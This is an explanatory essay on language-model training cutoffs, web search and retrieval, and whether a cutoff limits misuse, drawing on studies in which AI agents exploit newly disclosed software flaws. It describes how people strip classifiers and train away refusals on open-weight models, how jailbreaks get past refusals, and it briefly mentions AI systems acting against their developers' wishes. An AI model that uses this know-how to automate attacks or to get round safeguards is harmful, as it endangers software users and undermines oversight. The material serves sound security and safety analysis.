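# Training cutoffs, web search and misuse that depends on current information

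## What a training cutoff is and how models get past it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer collects a large body of writing, the training corpus, and then adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the program predicts that writing well. The developer stops collecting on some date, and the weights hold nothing newer. Developers publish that date as the model's training cutoff, which many call the knowledge cutoff.

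A model's training cutoff matters for safety because some kinds of misuse depend on recent facts, such as a software flaw disclosed last week, that a model cannot supply from its weights alone. This limit is a by-product of how developers build models rather than a deliberate safeguard, and most chatbots now have a web search tool that gets around it. Whether the limit still protects anything depends first on how old a model's knowledge actually is and how newer text reaches it.

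### From corpus to snapshot

Most of a training corpus usually comes from the web. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, saves copies of web pages and releases them in large batches. Developers filter these, remove duplicates and add other sources. Anthropic describes the training data for Claude Fable 5, its June 2026 model, as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning text that a program generated.

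A model's training data ends at a cutoff date. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) notes that Wikipedia receives an edit about every two seconds, but a trained model stays as it was because retraining it for each change would cost far too much. When asked about the present, the model answers from data collected before the cutoff. Nothing in its weights marks a fact as expired, so a year later it gives an answer that was right at the cutoff just as fluently, even if it is no longer true. A model's stored knowledge is what it can state in this way, without documents or tools.

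### Stated and effective cutoffs

Cheng and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested whether a model's knowledge extends evenly up to its cutoff date and then stops, as a single date suggests. They distinguished the cutoff a developer reports from the effective cutoff, which they defined separately for each source as the date of the version that the model matches best.

To find it they took some 5,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia articles and saved each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They fed the opening of each version to a model and measured its perplexity, a standard gauge of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

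PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens) )

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, about as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For each month the group averaged the scores, after dropping the highest and lowest 2.5 percent, and rescaled each model's curve to run from 0 to 1. The month at the bottom of the curve is the effective cutoff for Wikipedia. A second test used New York Times articles, 500 from each month between January 2016 and July 2020.

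For some models the two dates agreed. Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J were all trained on the Pile, an open corpus that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and their curves were lowest in exactly that month. The RedPajamas corpus includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best matched the articles as they stood in mid-2019, nearly four years earlier.

Because these corpora are public, the group could search them for an explanation, and it found two causes. The first is that new crawls contain many old pages. A crawler saves whatever is online that day, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites, and over 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents in the RedPajamas corpus were versions from before 2023. Excluding Wikipedia's own site does not help much, because the RefinedWeb corpus did so and still picked up Wikipedia text from other sites.

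The second cause is deduplication, the step that should remove repeated text but misses much of it. Cheng and colleagues found two versions of the article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their footnote numbers, and an article on the actor Adam Sandler that appeared ten times. Successful deduplication can also make the effective cutoff earlier. The Pile's builders had deliberately included their March 2020 Wikipedia three times. The Pythia model trained on the deduplicated corpus had an earlier effective cutoff because removing the extra copies gave more weight to the old ones scattered through the web crawl.

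Training data covers the last months before a cutoff thinly for two reasons. A page from 2019 can turn up in every later crawl, often with copies, while a page from the final month has only one chance to be collected. People also keep writing about events for years, so most of the text that will ever discuss those months does not yet exist when the corpus is frozen.

An early effective cutoff may not offer extra protection, for two reasons. First, perplexity identifies the version a model fits best, but the curves are often shallow, so a model that fits 2019 best may still have learned plenty from 2023. Its late knowledge is patchy, and a safeguard would need it to be absent. Second, the skew is not inevitable. Cheng and colleagues ran the same test on Google's Gemma and found a much later effective cutoff than for its contemporaries Mistral and LLaMA-2. Because Gemma's training data is not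 public, they could not check that result against it, as they could with Olmo, a fully open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), Ai2's own account of the study, emphasizes this difference. That involves some self-interest, but the emphasis is fair, because outsiders can confirm what went into a model only when its developer publishes the corpus.

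### How far behind the current models are

The models in that study are small and old by the standards of late 2026, but at least one developer acknowledges the same unevenness in a current product. Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives a knowledge cutoff of March 2026 but says that in some domains the model's knowledge stops at January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. The most likely explanation is that Google added newer text on some subjects to an older base. The card does not list the subjects, so a user cannot tell in advance which date applies to a question.

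Other developers disclose less. Anthropic's reference page *Claude Fable 5.1* has separate entries for a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff", suggesting that the two can differ, but it gives June 2026 for both. If Cheng and colleagues are right about how corpora age, the reliable cutoff should be somewhat earlier. OpenAI's equivalent page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a single date, 30 April 2026. The *GPT-6.2 Astra* entry in the software directory TrustList gives 18 May 2026 for that newer model.

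Subtracting these dates from the release dates shows how long each model took to reach the public. Google and Anthropic give the release dates for their own models. The release dates for OpenAI's two models come from Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
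| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 126 days, about 4 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 5 to 6 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, older domains | January 2025 | 2 September 2026 | 19 to 20 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 May 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 183 days, about 6 months |

A newer model may have the same cutoff as its predecessor, or one only slightly later. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, but its cutoff is only 18 days later. On a support page, Anthropic lists January 2026 as the cutoff for three successive models, Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

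A model's knowledge is a few months out of date at release, and the gap grows daily until the developer retires the model or users move to another. Anthropic promises to keep Fable 5.1 available until at least September 2027, by which time its stored knowledge will be more than a year old.

### What happens when a model searches

The simplest way past a cutoff is to write the missing fact into the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. In June 2026, after Claude Fable 5's training cutoff, Anthropic suspended access to the model for about three weeks to comply with US export controls. Anthropic added a notice about the suspension to Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a weblog on language models, quoted the notice, which gives the dates and adds that "Claude knows about them only from this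 notice". This gave the model the information without any change to its weights.

Retrieval automates this by fetching documents while the model is in use and placing them in its prompt. With a web search tool, it works as follows.

1. The model, given a question, writes a search query in place of an answer. The query is ordinary generated text in a format that the surrounding software recognises.
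2. That software sends the query to a search engine, receives a list of results and fetches some of the pages, or passages from them.
3. It inserts the fetched text into the prompt, next to the user's question.
4. The model generates its answer from everything now in the prompt. If the pages fall short, it can write another query and go round again.

A model without retrieval draws its answer from p(answer | question; θ), where θ stands for the weights. A model with retrieval uses the same weights but draws its answer from p(answer | question, documents; θ), which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The skills of reading, summarising and applying a text are stored in the weights and hardly go out of date, so one current page can make up for old training data on the point it covers. Models can take in a lot of text this way. GPT-6 Astra, for example, accepts up to 922,000 tokens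 of input, the length of several long novels. But once the conversation ends, the model again has only what it learned in training.

A chatbot's system must first decide whether to search at all, and that decision can be wrong. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about the raid, and ChatGPT replied that it had not happened. Wired attributed the error to the model's training cutoff, which was September 2024. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, reported in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) that it asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the raid, and this time the chatbot searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is very unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The Tow Center concluded that the fault lay instead in routing,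 the automated choice of which questions trigger a search. Companies limit searches because they cost money and take time. One repeated question is weak evidence of how often routing fails, but it shows that the same model's answers can be current or sixteen months out of date depending on whether it searches, a choice the user may never see.

Retrieval systems differ in what they can reach. The narrowest search a fixed collection of documents. OpenAI's "file search", for instance, looks only through files and databases that a customer supplies. The cutoff for such a collection is, in effect, the date of the last upload, but a recent upload can still give the model information newer than its training data without any contact with the web. A web search tool reaches whatever a search engine has indexed, and search engines index news within hours. The query passes through a service that someone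 operates and can restrict. Anthropic notes, for instance, that an organisation's administrator can disable web search for Claude.

A browsing agent goes further than a search tool because it acts on what it finds. Google's Antigravity Agent can plan a task, write and run code, manage files and browse the web inside an isolated machine. Google's separate Computer Use tool lets a model operate a browser step by step. A browsing agent can follow links, use a site's own search box, or download a file and examine it. It can therefore reach material that no search engine would have returned for the original question, and it makes many small decisions about what to retrieve, while a search tool makes one or two.

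### Refusals, classifiers and control of the weights

A model may fail to help with something harmful because it lacks a fact or because its developers trained it to refuse. In refusal training, developers train the model further on examples in which the right response to a dangerous request is to decline. Refusal is a learned behaviour, so the model may well be able to do what it declines to do. Developers also watch for over-refusal, which Anthropic defines as refusing to respond to benign prompts.

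Classifiers are separate programs around the model. An input classifier screens each prompt before the model receives it, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. Anthropic sells the same weights under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, as having Fable 5's capabilities "without the safety classifiers". This screening is blunt. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when independent testers ran Fable 5 on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, the rate of fallback to a weaker model reached 100 percent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page explains that most applications using the current Fable 5.2 pass flagged cybersecurity questions to the older Opus 4.8. The answers then come from a model whose stored knowledge ends in January 2026 instead of June.

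All of this assumes that the developer runs the model. Users can reach a closed-weight model only through the developer's service, where the developer can screen prompts, log queries and switch search off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, as the Johns Hopkins group did with Olmo. They can then leave out the classifiers, train the refusals away and connect whatever search tool they like. The training cutoff is the only limit that comes with the download, and they can move it later by training the model further on more recent text.

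## The argument that a cutoff protects, premise by premise

A training cutoff prevents misuse only if four things are true together.

1. The misuse needs a fact newer than the cutoff.
2. The model cannot infer that fact from older text.
3. Neither the user nor a tool will supply it.
4. Without it, the model's help is worth much less.

Suppose a criminal wants to use a model whose training data ends in June to break into a company's servers through a flaw that the software's maker disclosed in October. The cutoff protects the company if the model cannot find the flaw by itself, the criminal has neither a search tool nor a copy of the disclosure, and general advice on hacking is not enough. If the criminal pastes the disclosure into the prompt, that alone removes the protection.

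### Which misuse needs new facts

The best data on the age of the facts criminals use come from software security. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws for which evidence of attacks first appeared in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The longer edition of the report, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), sorts the flaws by their age when attacked. Attackers used 116 of them on or before the day of publication, 75 within the next month, 156 later in the first year and 148 after more than a year.

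A model one year past its cutoff would have missed the disclosure of 70 percent of these flaws, so this kind of attack often does need information from after the cutoff. But the count includes each flaw only once, when attacks on it begin, so it leaves out continuing attacks on flaws that have been exploited for years. Old flaws also keep becoming new targets. Cisco Talos' *Patch, track, repeat* reports that 94 of the 241 flaws added in 2025 to the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws had identifiers from 2024 or earlier. Some of those were probably only weeks old, but others dated back as far as 2007, a period that every current model's training data covers.

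For biological and chemical weapons, the premise mostly fails. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's safety framework as setting its "High" threshold at meaningful help that lets a novice create "known biological or chemical threats". Governments developed such weapons for much of the twentieth century, and the underlying science is in old journals and textbooks, so moving a model's cutoff back ten years would not remove that science from its training data.

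Other misuse needs no particular fact. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtered training data, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowledge from propensities. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so they expect a developer can keep it out of a model by removing those documents. A propensity, such as writing abusive text, does not depend on precise knowledge, and removing documents does much less to prevent it. The same should hold for a cutoff, since insults and threats hardly go out of date.

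| Misuse | Newest fact it needs | Protection from a cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Attack through a newly disclosed flaw | The disclosure, days to months old | Yes, until someone supplies the disclosure |
| Fraud that mentions this week's news or the target's new job | Hours to weeks old | Some, though a vaguer message may still work |
| Attack through an old flaw that the target never patched | Years old | None |
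| Search for a flaw that nobody has published | None, but it needs the program | None |
| Production of a known chemical or biological weapon | Mostly decades old | None |
| Harassment, or a scam with no topical content | None | None |

This table has no clear place for an old fact that is hard to find. European Security & Defence's *Doomsday or business as usual* (2024) compares weapons knowledge with recipes for chocolate cheesecake. A model has access to thousands of recipes, but not to every one ever written, because some are in old cookbooks that nobody has put online. Such a fact may be missing from a model's training data whatever its cutoff. Scanned old print can also be hard to train on. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford describe a model they trained entirely on text from before 1931. They found that, for the same amount of computing, training on ordinary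 machine transcriptions gave only 30 percent of the performance of training on human transcriptions.

In these cases the protection comes from obscurity. If an archive scans a forgotten seventy-year-old manual in August, a model with a June cutoff lacks its contents, but the next model may have them. The first premise is therefore about when a fact entered the text that developers collect, which can be long after someone discovered it. This protection weakens with later cutoffs, as more old documents go online.

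### New facts that a model can work out

Only some new facts follow from old ones. For example, ChatGPT could not have learned of Maduro's capture through any amount of reasoning over older text.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, measured how well models predict events they have not read about. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They scored each answer, a probability p, with the Brier score, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

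The most useful comparison covers questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, scored a worse 0.204, roughly what someone would get by always giving the true outcome a 55 percent chance. On questions newer than both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did better than DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring 0.21 to its 0.23, so the earlier gap was not simply due to GPT-5.1 being a worse forecaster. This is one pair of models, both now about a year old, but the result suggests that a model is often close to guessing about events it has not read about.

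Levine, Duvenaud and Radford tested Talkie over a longer period by measuring how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. New names and vocabulary must account for part of that rise, so it does not measure foresight alone. The researchers also propose testing whether such a model could arrive at inventions made soon after its cutoff, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935.

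A model can sometimes infer a fact that no document in its training data states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes models trained on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. A model could identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it without writing out its reasoning. Such inference was unreliable, especially with smaller models and more complex patterns. A model could likewise infer a fact that was stated only after its training cutoff if earlier text contains enough hints.

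Software flaws are the important case of a fact that is new but derivable. A flaw disclosed yesterday may have been in the program for years, and anyone with the code could have looked for it. Garrity counted 1,061 flaws whose discovery involved AI. Attackers are known to have used only 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, which is about the same rate as for all flaws. He concludes that the danger has been real but modest so far. However, his count covers only reported flaws, and an attacker who finds a flaw with a model has good reason not to report it.

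Automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice is one of two ways a model can reach a "High" cybersecurity rating under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and in 2026 it announced that it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for a newer model. The second premise therefore gets weaker for software as models improve, but it remains strong for arrests, deaths, appointments and new addresses.

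### Facts that the user or a tool supplies

The third premise is the easiest to refute, because a user can paste current information into the prompt. A criminal can do this with a security advisory, just as Anthropic did with the news of Claude Fable 5's suspension.

Talkie was trained only on text from before 1931, none of which describes a modern programming language, yet it could write some correct new Python programs when the researchers put several short ones in its prompt. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, it produced the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All its successes were one-line programs or small changes to the examples, and it did far worse than a similar model trained on the web. A current model has already been trained on programming, so it needs only the new detail in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also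 found that models trained without text on dangerous biology could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt.

A user can paste a recent fact into a model only if they know it exists. A cutoff therefore holds back someone who has a goal but does not know which recent fact would serve it, and who uses a model without search. If the model can search, that person only has to describe the goal. A cutoff did nothing to hold back professional attackers, who follow new disclosures closely. Those who exploited 116 flaws on or before the day of publication had the facts before the public did.

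### What the missing fact is worth

A missing fact may matter a great deal or hardly at all. If a model does not know which part of a program contains a flaw, it has to examine the whole program, which is much harder than working from a description of the flaw. A fraudulent email with the target's old job title is less convincing, but it may still succeed, and the sender can correct the title.

Long projects depend even less on any one recent fact. *Risky Business*, published by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, cites OpenAI research which found that turning a biological agent into a weapon would probably take repeated questions over weeks or months. In that case, a model mostly explains concepts and corrects mistakes, which it can do with knowledge from old textbooks.

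Because all four premises have to hold, the protection is a product:

protection = n × u × s × d

The share of a model's usefulness to attackers that a cutoff removes is n × u × s × d, where n is the share of attempts that need a newer fact, u is the share of those in which the model cannot infer the fact, s is the share of those in which nobody supplies it, and d is the fraction of the model's usefulness that is then lost. For attacks through software flaws, I use 0.7 for n, from VulnCheck's figures for a model a year past its cutoff, and invented values for the rest. If u and d are both 0.8 and users paste in the fact half the time, making s 0.5, the cutoff removes about 22 percent of the model's usefulness to attackers. If a search tool then finds the fact in nine of every ten remaining cases, s falls to 0.05 and the protection falls to about 2 percent. For a weapon that rests on decades-old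 science, n is near zero, so the cutoff gives almost no protection whatever the other values are.

### Ignorance by date, filtering, unlearning and refusal

A cutoff is one of several reasons a model may fail to give a dangerous answer. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) divides deliberate safeguards into those that gate a capability and those that shape it. Refusal training and monitoring gate knowledge that the model still has. Removing text before training and erasing knowledge afterwards both shape what the model can do.

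The difference matters when someone uses a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's refusals. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the research group that led the study of the same name, points out that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to help if it lacks the knowledge. A cutoff has the same advantage, because no prompt can draw out a disclosure that the model never read, unless the prompt contains it or gives the model enough to work it out.

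A filter that drops papers about a pathogen from training data leaves mentions of it in textbooks, patents and news stories, from which a model might piece together some of the knowledge. A training cutoff removes both the first report of a new event and the commentary on it, because all of it was written after the cutoff. For a single surprising event, a cutoff therefore leaves a model more completely ignorant than most filtering would.

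A cutoff is clean in this way only because a crawler cannot save a page before someone writes it. Talkie's makers had to sort old text from new by its apparent date, and some later text got through, partly because documents can have wrong dates or introductions by modern editors. The finished model contains some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Later rounds of training can also add newer facts to ordinary models, and *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding where a model's knowledge ends, warns that these rounds may add knowledge differently from the main one.

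Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. It costs less than training again on filtered data, but Anthropic notes that existing methods can struggle to remove harmful content completely without damaging other abilities. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing methods failed once the researchers compressed the model to four bits per weight, a routine way to run it on cheaper hardware. Compression adds no information, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

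Telling a model to pretend it doesn't know something works even worse. Li and colleagues instructed their nine models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, then compared the models' forecasts of events covered in their training data with forecasts of events too recent to be in any model's training data. The instruction closed 48 percent of the gap between the two. It closed 91 percent on business questions but only 33 percent on politics, perhaps because elections get so much coverage.

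The problem rarely showed in the models' written reasoning. Among models trained to reason, 98.8 percent of the explanations did not mention later events, but these models had a larger remaining gap than the others, 0.097 against 0.067 on the Brier scale. The comparison between GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on the same questions is evidence against the explanation that questions about later events are simply harder. A developer therefore cannot recreate the effect of an early cutoff by writing one into the system prompt.

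### Nobody sets the date for safety

A developer who uses filtering, unlearning or refusal training chooses what to withhold and can test whether the method worked. The training schedule sets the date of a cutoff, and no one chooses or checks which dangerous facts fall before or after it.

Suppose a developer stops collecting training text on 1 January, releases the model on 1 July and replaces it the following 1 January. The model's training data is 6 months out of date at release and 12 months out of date when the model is replaced. If the replacement also took 6 months to prepare, its cutoff is 1 July, so the switch reduces the lag from 12 months back to 6.

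If one software flaw becomes public on 2 January and another on 30 June of the same year, both enter the stored knowledge of the developer's models on the next 1 January, when the replacement comes out. The first is therefore missing for almost twelve months and the second for about six. The delay doesn't depend on how dangerous a flaw is or how many companies have patched it. On this schedule no fact is missing for more than a year, and 148 of VulnCheck's 495 flaws were already more than a year old when attacks on them began.

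An attacker can also choose among developers. Anyone who found Gemini 3.8 Flash out of date on its release day could use Claude Fable 5.1, whose stated cutoff is three months later. The cutoff that matters is the latest one among the sufficiently capable models available to the attacker. Developers compete to offer current knowledge, which tends to shorten how long a cutoff protects.

### Buying time until models can look things up

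The idea that a model's ignorance could delay misuse dates from a time when few models could search the web. An early forum post, *On excluding dangerous information from training*, proposed that developers leave certain knowledge about hacking and biological weapons out of training data. Its author, who had a background in cybersecurity, argued that a small classifier could find most of the relevant text. Models then needed many examples to learn anything, so a filter that missed some documents would still be mostly effective. The material to be excluded was narrow enough that most users would not notice its absence.

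According to the post, a model without this knowledge could regain it by looking the material up, for instance on the internet, if it were "sufficiently agentic" and good enough at learning from its prompt, or by inventing the techniques itself if it were capable enough. The author expected both abilities to emerge later than other dangers from AI and thought the delay could leave significant time for safety research. The passage is about AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, but the reasoning applies equally to a person who directs a system with these abilities.

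One reader objected that a model with no knowledge of security would write insecure programs. The author replied that developers should keep material on common mistakes and how to avoid them, but that knowing the particular flaws found in the past few years doesn't help anyone write safe code, while it does help people attack unpatched systems. A cutoff happens to exclude the newest of these flaws, and the reader was persuaded.

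Since then, models have met the condition about agents. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, and as a precaution classified it as having High capability in biology. Forecasting is a cleaner test of whether a system can find and use fresh facts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system from the company Cassi AI that breaks a question into parts, writes search queries, retrieves current material and discards anything irrelevant or out of date. In July 2026 its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, but the institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. A newer contest with live human opponents had a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval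 Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The condition about invention is at least partly met in software, where people have used AI to find flaws. Another assumption in the post is that a malicious user who wanted the missing knowledge would have to train an advanced model, or obtain a model's weights and train it further, which would take skill, money and time. A user whose model has a search tool needs none of these to get that knowledge.

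## Misuse that needs current facts: new software flaws, people and events

The most direct measurements of how much current information helps attackers come from studies of attacks on software. Testers can compare how well a model exploits a recent flaw with and without a description of it. A similar comparison is possible for attacks on people, though the facts a model lacks about them are often obscure as well as new.

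### What a flaw's description is worth

A one-day flaw is a publicly known software flaw that some users have not yet patched. Many of these flaws have an entry in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, a public catalogue that gives each flaw a number and a short description. The entry often leaves out how to attack the flaw, so an attacker still has to write an exploit, a program or input that takes advantage of it.

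Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested how well GPT-4, a model now long out of date, could do this. They gathered 15 flaws in open-source software, 14 of them from the CVE list, and rebuilt each one on an isolated system. They connected GPT-4 to a terminal, a browser, web search results and a tool for running code. With the public description of the flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15, or 87 percent, at least once in five tries. Without the description it exploited one, or 7 percent. The share of its success that depended on the description was

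(87 − 7) / 87 ≈ 0.92

or about 92 percent. These are best-of-five figures, and a single try with the description worked 40 percent of the time. Nine other models, including GPT-3.5, exploited nothing even with the descriptions.

GPT-4's training data ended on 6 November 2023, and 11 of the 15 flaws became public after that. Given a short description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited nine of those 11, or 82 percent. The cutoff therefore gave very little protection once someone supplied the descriptions.

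The 92 percent does not measure the effect of the cutoff. Four of the flaws were older than GPT-4's cutoff, including one from 2017 and one from 2021. GPT-4 exploited all four when given the descriptions. Without them, it exploited only one flaw in the whole set, so it must have failed on at least three that its training data could have covered. A model may have been trained on text about a flaw and still not connect it with the program it is attacking.

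The description helped GPT-4 both find the flaws and exploit them. Without it, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but turned only one of those five into a working exploit.

Fang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the descriptions, so it did not have to search for them. GPT-4 also had a web search tool, and they do not report switching it off for the runs without descriptions. If it stayed on, the 7 percent result came from a model that could search but had not been told what to search for. An attacker can easily find the descriptions in a free public database, but someone has to know which entry matters.

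*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison with a newer model, GPT-4o, on 40 flaws in web applications. All were rated "critical" in severity, and nearly all became public in May and June 2024. In the paper's zero-day setting, the model received the application's address and a list of goals, such as reading a secret table in the application's database. In the one-day setting, it also received the flaw's public description. The best results over five attempts were 13 percent (about five flaws) in the zero-day setting and 25 percent (about ten) in the one-day setting. By the same arithmetic as before, 48 percent of the one-day success depended on the description.

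That figure is uncertain because the paper's introduction assigns the 13 percent to the one-day setting, which conflicts with its results section. Zhu and colleagues also ran GPT-4o inside three different agent programs, and one of them, AutoGPT, did better without the descriptions than with them. They found from the logs that AutoGPT, when it had no description, sometimes found an easier flaw than the one described. In a payroll application, for instance, it got in through the login form, although the published flaw was on another page. A description is therefore less useful to an attacker who is willing to exploit any flaw.

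Both experiments were cheap to run. Fang and colleagues paid $3.52 per try, or $8.80 per success, and estimated that a human expert would need half an hour and cost $25. Their estimate for the human looks low, since Zhu and colleagues spent 5 to 24 hours of human work setting up and exploiting each flaw in their study. An attempt by GPT-4o on one of those flaws cost $0.60 to $1.70.

### From a CVE number to a working exploit

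Fifteen or 40 flaws are a small sample of the tens of thousands that become public each year. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, automated the whole process to run it on hundreds of flaws. Their system, CVE-GENIE, needs only a CVE number to start and produces test cases for security research.

1. An ordinary script downloads the vulnerable version of the program, along with the CVE description and any security advisory or patch that the entry links to.
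2. A language model condenses these documents into notes.
3. Other models install the program and get it running.
4. Another model writes an exploit and runs it.
5. A further model writes a test that checks whether the exploit really worked.

CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of 841 software flaws, or 51 percent, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. All 841 became public between June 2024 and May 2025. CVE-GENIE used two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, with a training cutoff of May 2024, so neither could have learned about these flaws in training. More than half of the 428 had no published example of an attack to copy. For comparison, Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier project in which security experts spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux flaws, almost ten hours each.

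In the test by Fang and colleagues, a person supplied the description of the flaw, but CVE-GENIE's script fetches it, so the only current fact a user has to provide is the flaw's number. The model does not have to search the web, so a developer could not stop a system like this by switching off the model's search tool.

To test which documents mattered, Ullah and colleagues also took 15 of the easier flaws, all of which CVE-GENIE could reproduce with complete information, and removed one kind of document at a time. It reproduced 11 without the security advisories and 10 without the patches. With only the CVE description and the program's code, it still reproduced 9.

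Reproducing a flaw in a laboratory is easier than breaking into a defended company. Some of the exploits only crash a program, and CVE-GENIE's success rate ranged from 73 percent for software libraries to 8 percent (one flaw of 13) for blockchain and financial software. The models also needed the work to be divided among several agents. When Ullah and colleagues merged all the roles into a single agent, it reproduced none of the 15 easier flaws.

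### Models that find flaws themselves

The studies from 2024 and 2025 suggest that a model is much more dangerous when someone tells it about a software flaw. That conclusion is weaker for the strongest models of 2026, because they can find flaws nobody has described.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it first released only to selected partners. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the model the code of widely used programs on machines with no internet connection and asked it to look for flaws. It found zero-day flaws, which are unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. Carlini and colleagues report thousands more flaws that they rate as serious. Anthropic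 hired professional reviewers, who checked 198 of the reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of them.

The second of the four premises fails here because the model can work out the missing fact from the program itself. Carlini and colleagues point out that it could not have recalled these flaws, because nobody had written about them before. It also had no internet connection, so it could not have looked them up. A training cutoff therefore gives no protection against a flaw that has been in the code for 27 years.

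Carlini and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws it had found in part of the Firefox browser, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with a later model, Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

Anthropic sells these models and has a reason to present them as powerful, but later events support the main claim. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws. The researchers also found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), can build complete exploits on its own, so an attacker no longer needs access to Anthropic's model.

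Public statistics show the same trend. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. That count includes flaws found without AI, but Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. At least in the first half of the year, attacks lagged behind discoveries, and Garrity found few attacks on flaws that AI had helped to find.

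### Why fresh fixes still help attackers

A model that can find flaws by itself may still work faster with a hint. A patch is a very good hint because it shows where the fault was by changing that part of the program. Carlini and colleagues call a patch "a roadmap to the bug" and consider known but unpatched flaws in some ways the more dangerous kind.

*CyberBinGym* (2026) measured how much a patch helps current agents build exploits. The test uses programs as companies ship them, without readable source code. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6, could demonstrate a flaw in 88 percent of tasks but built a complete exploit in only 20 percent. On a subset of 20 tasks, it succeeded in building an exploit for two without the patched version of the program and for five with it. Sometimes the agent used the patch to go straight to a usable flaw. In other cases it learned from the patch that its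 first find was unsuitable and moved on to a different flaw.

| Study | Model | Current fact supplied | Success with it | Success without it | Share that depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4 | Description of the flaw | 87% | 7% | 92% |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Description of the flaw | 25% | 13% | 48% |
| *CyberBinGym* | GPT-5.6 | Patched program | 25% | 10% | 60% |

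The tasks differ too much for the last column to show a trend. But in each study, the best results with the current fact were at least about twice as good as those without it, even for a 2026 agent that finds most flaws unaided.

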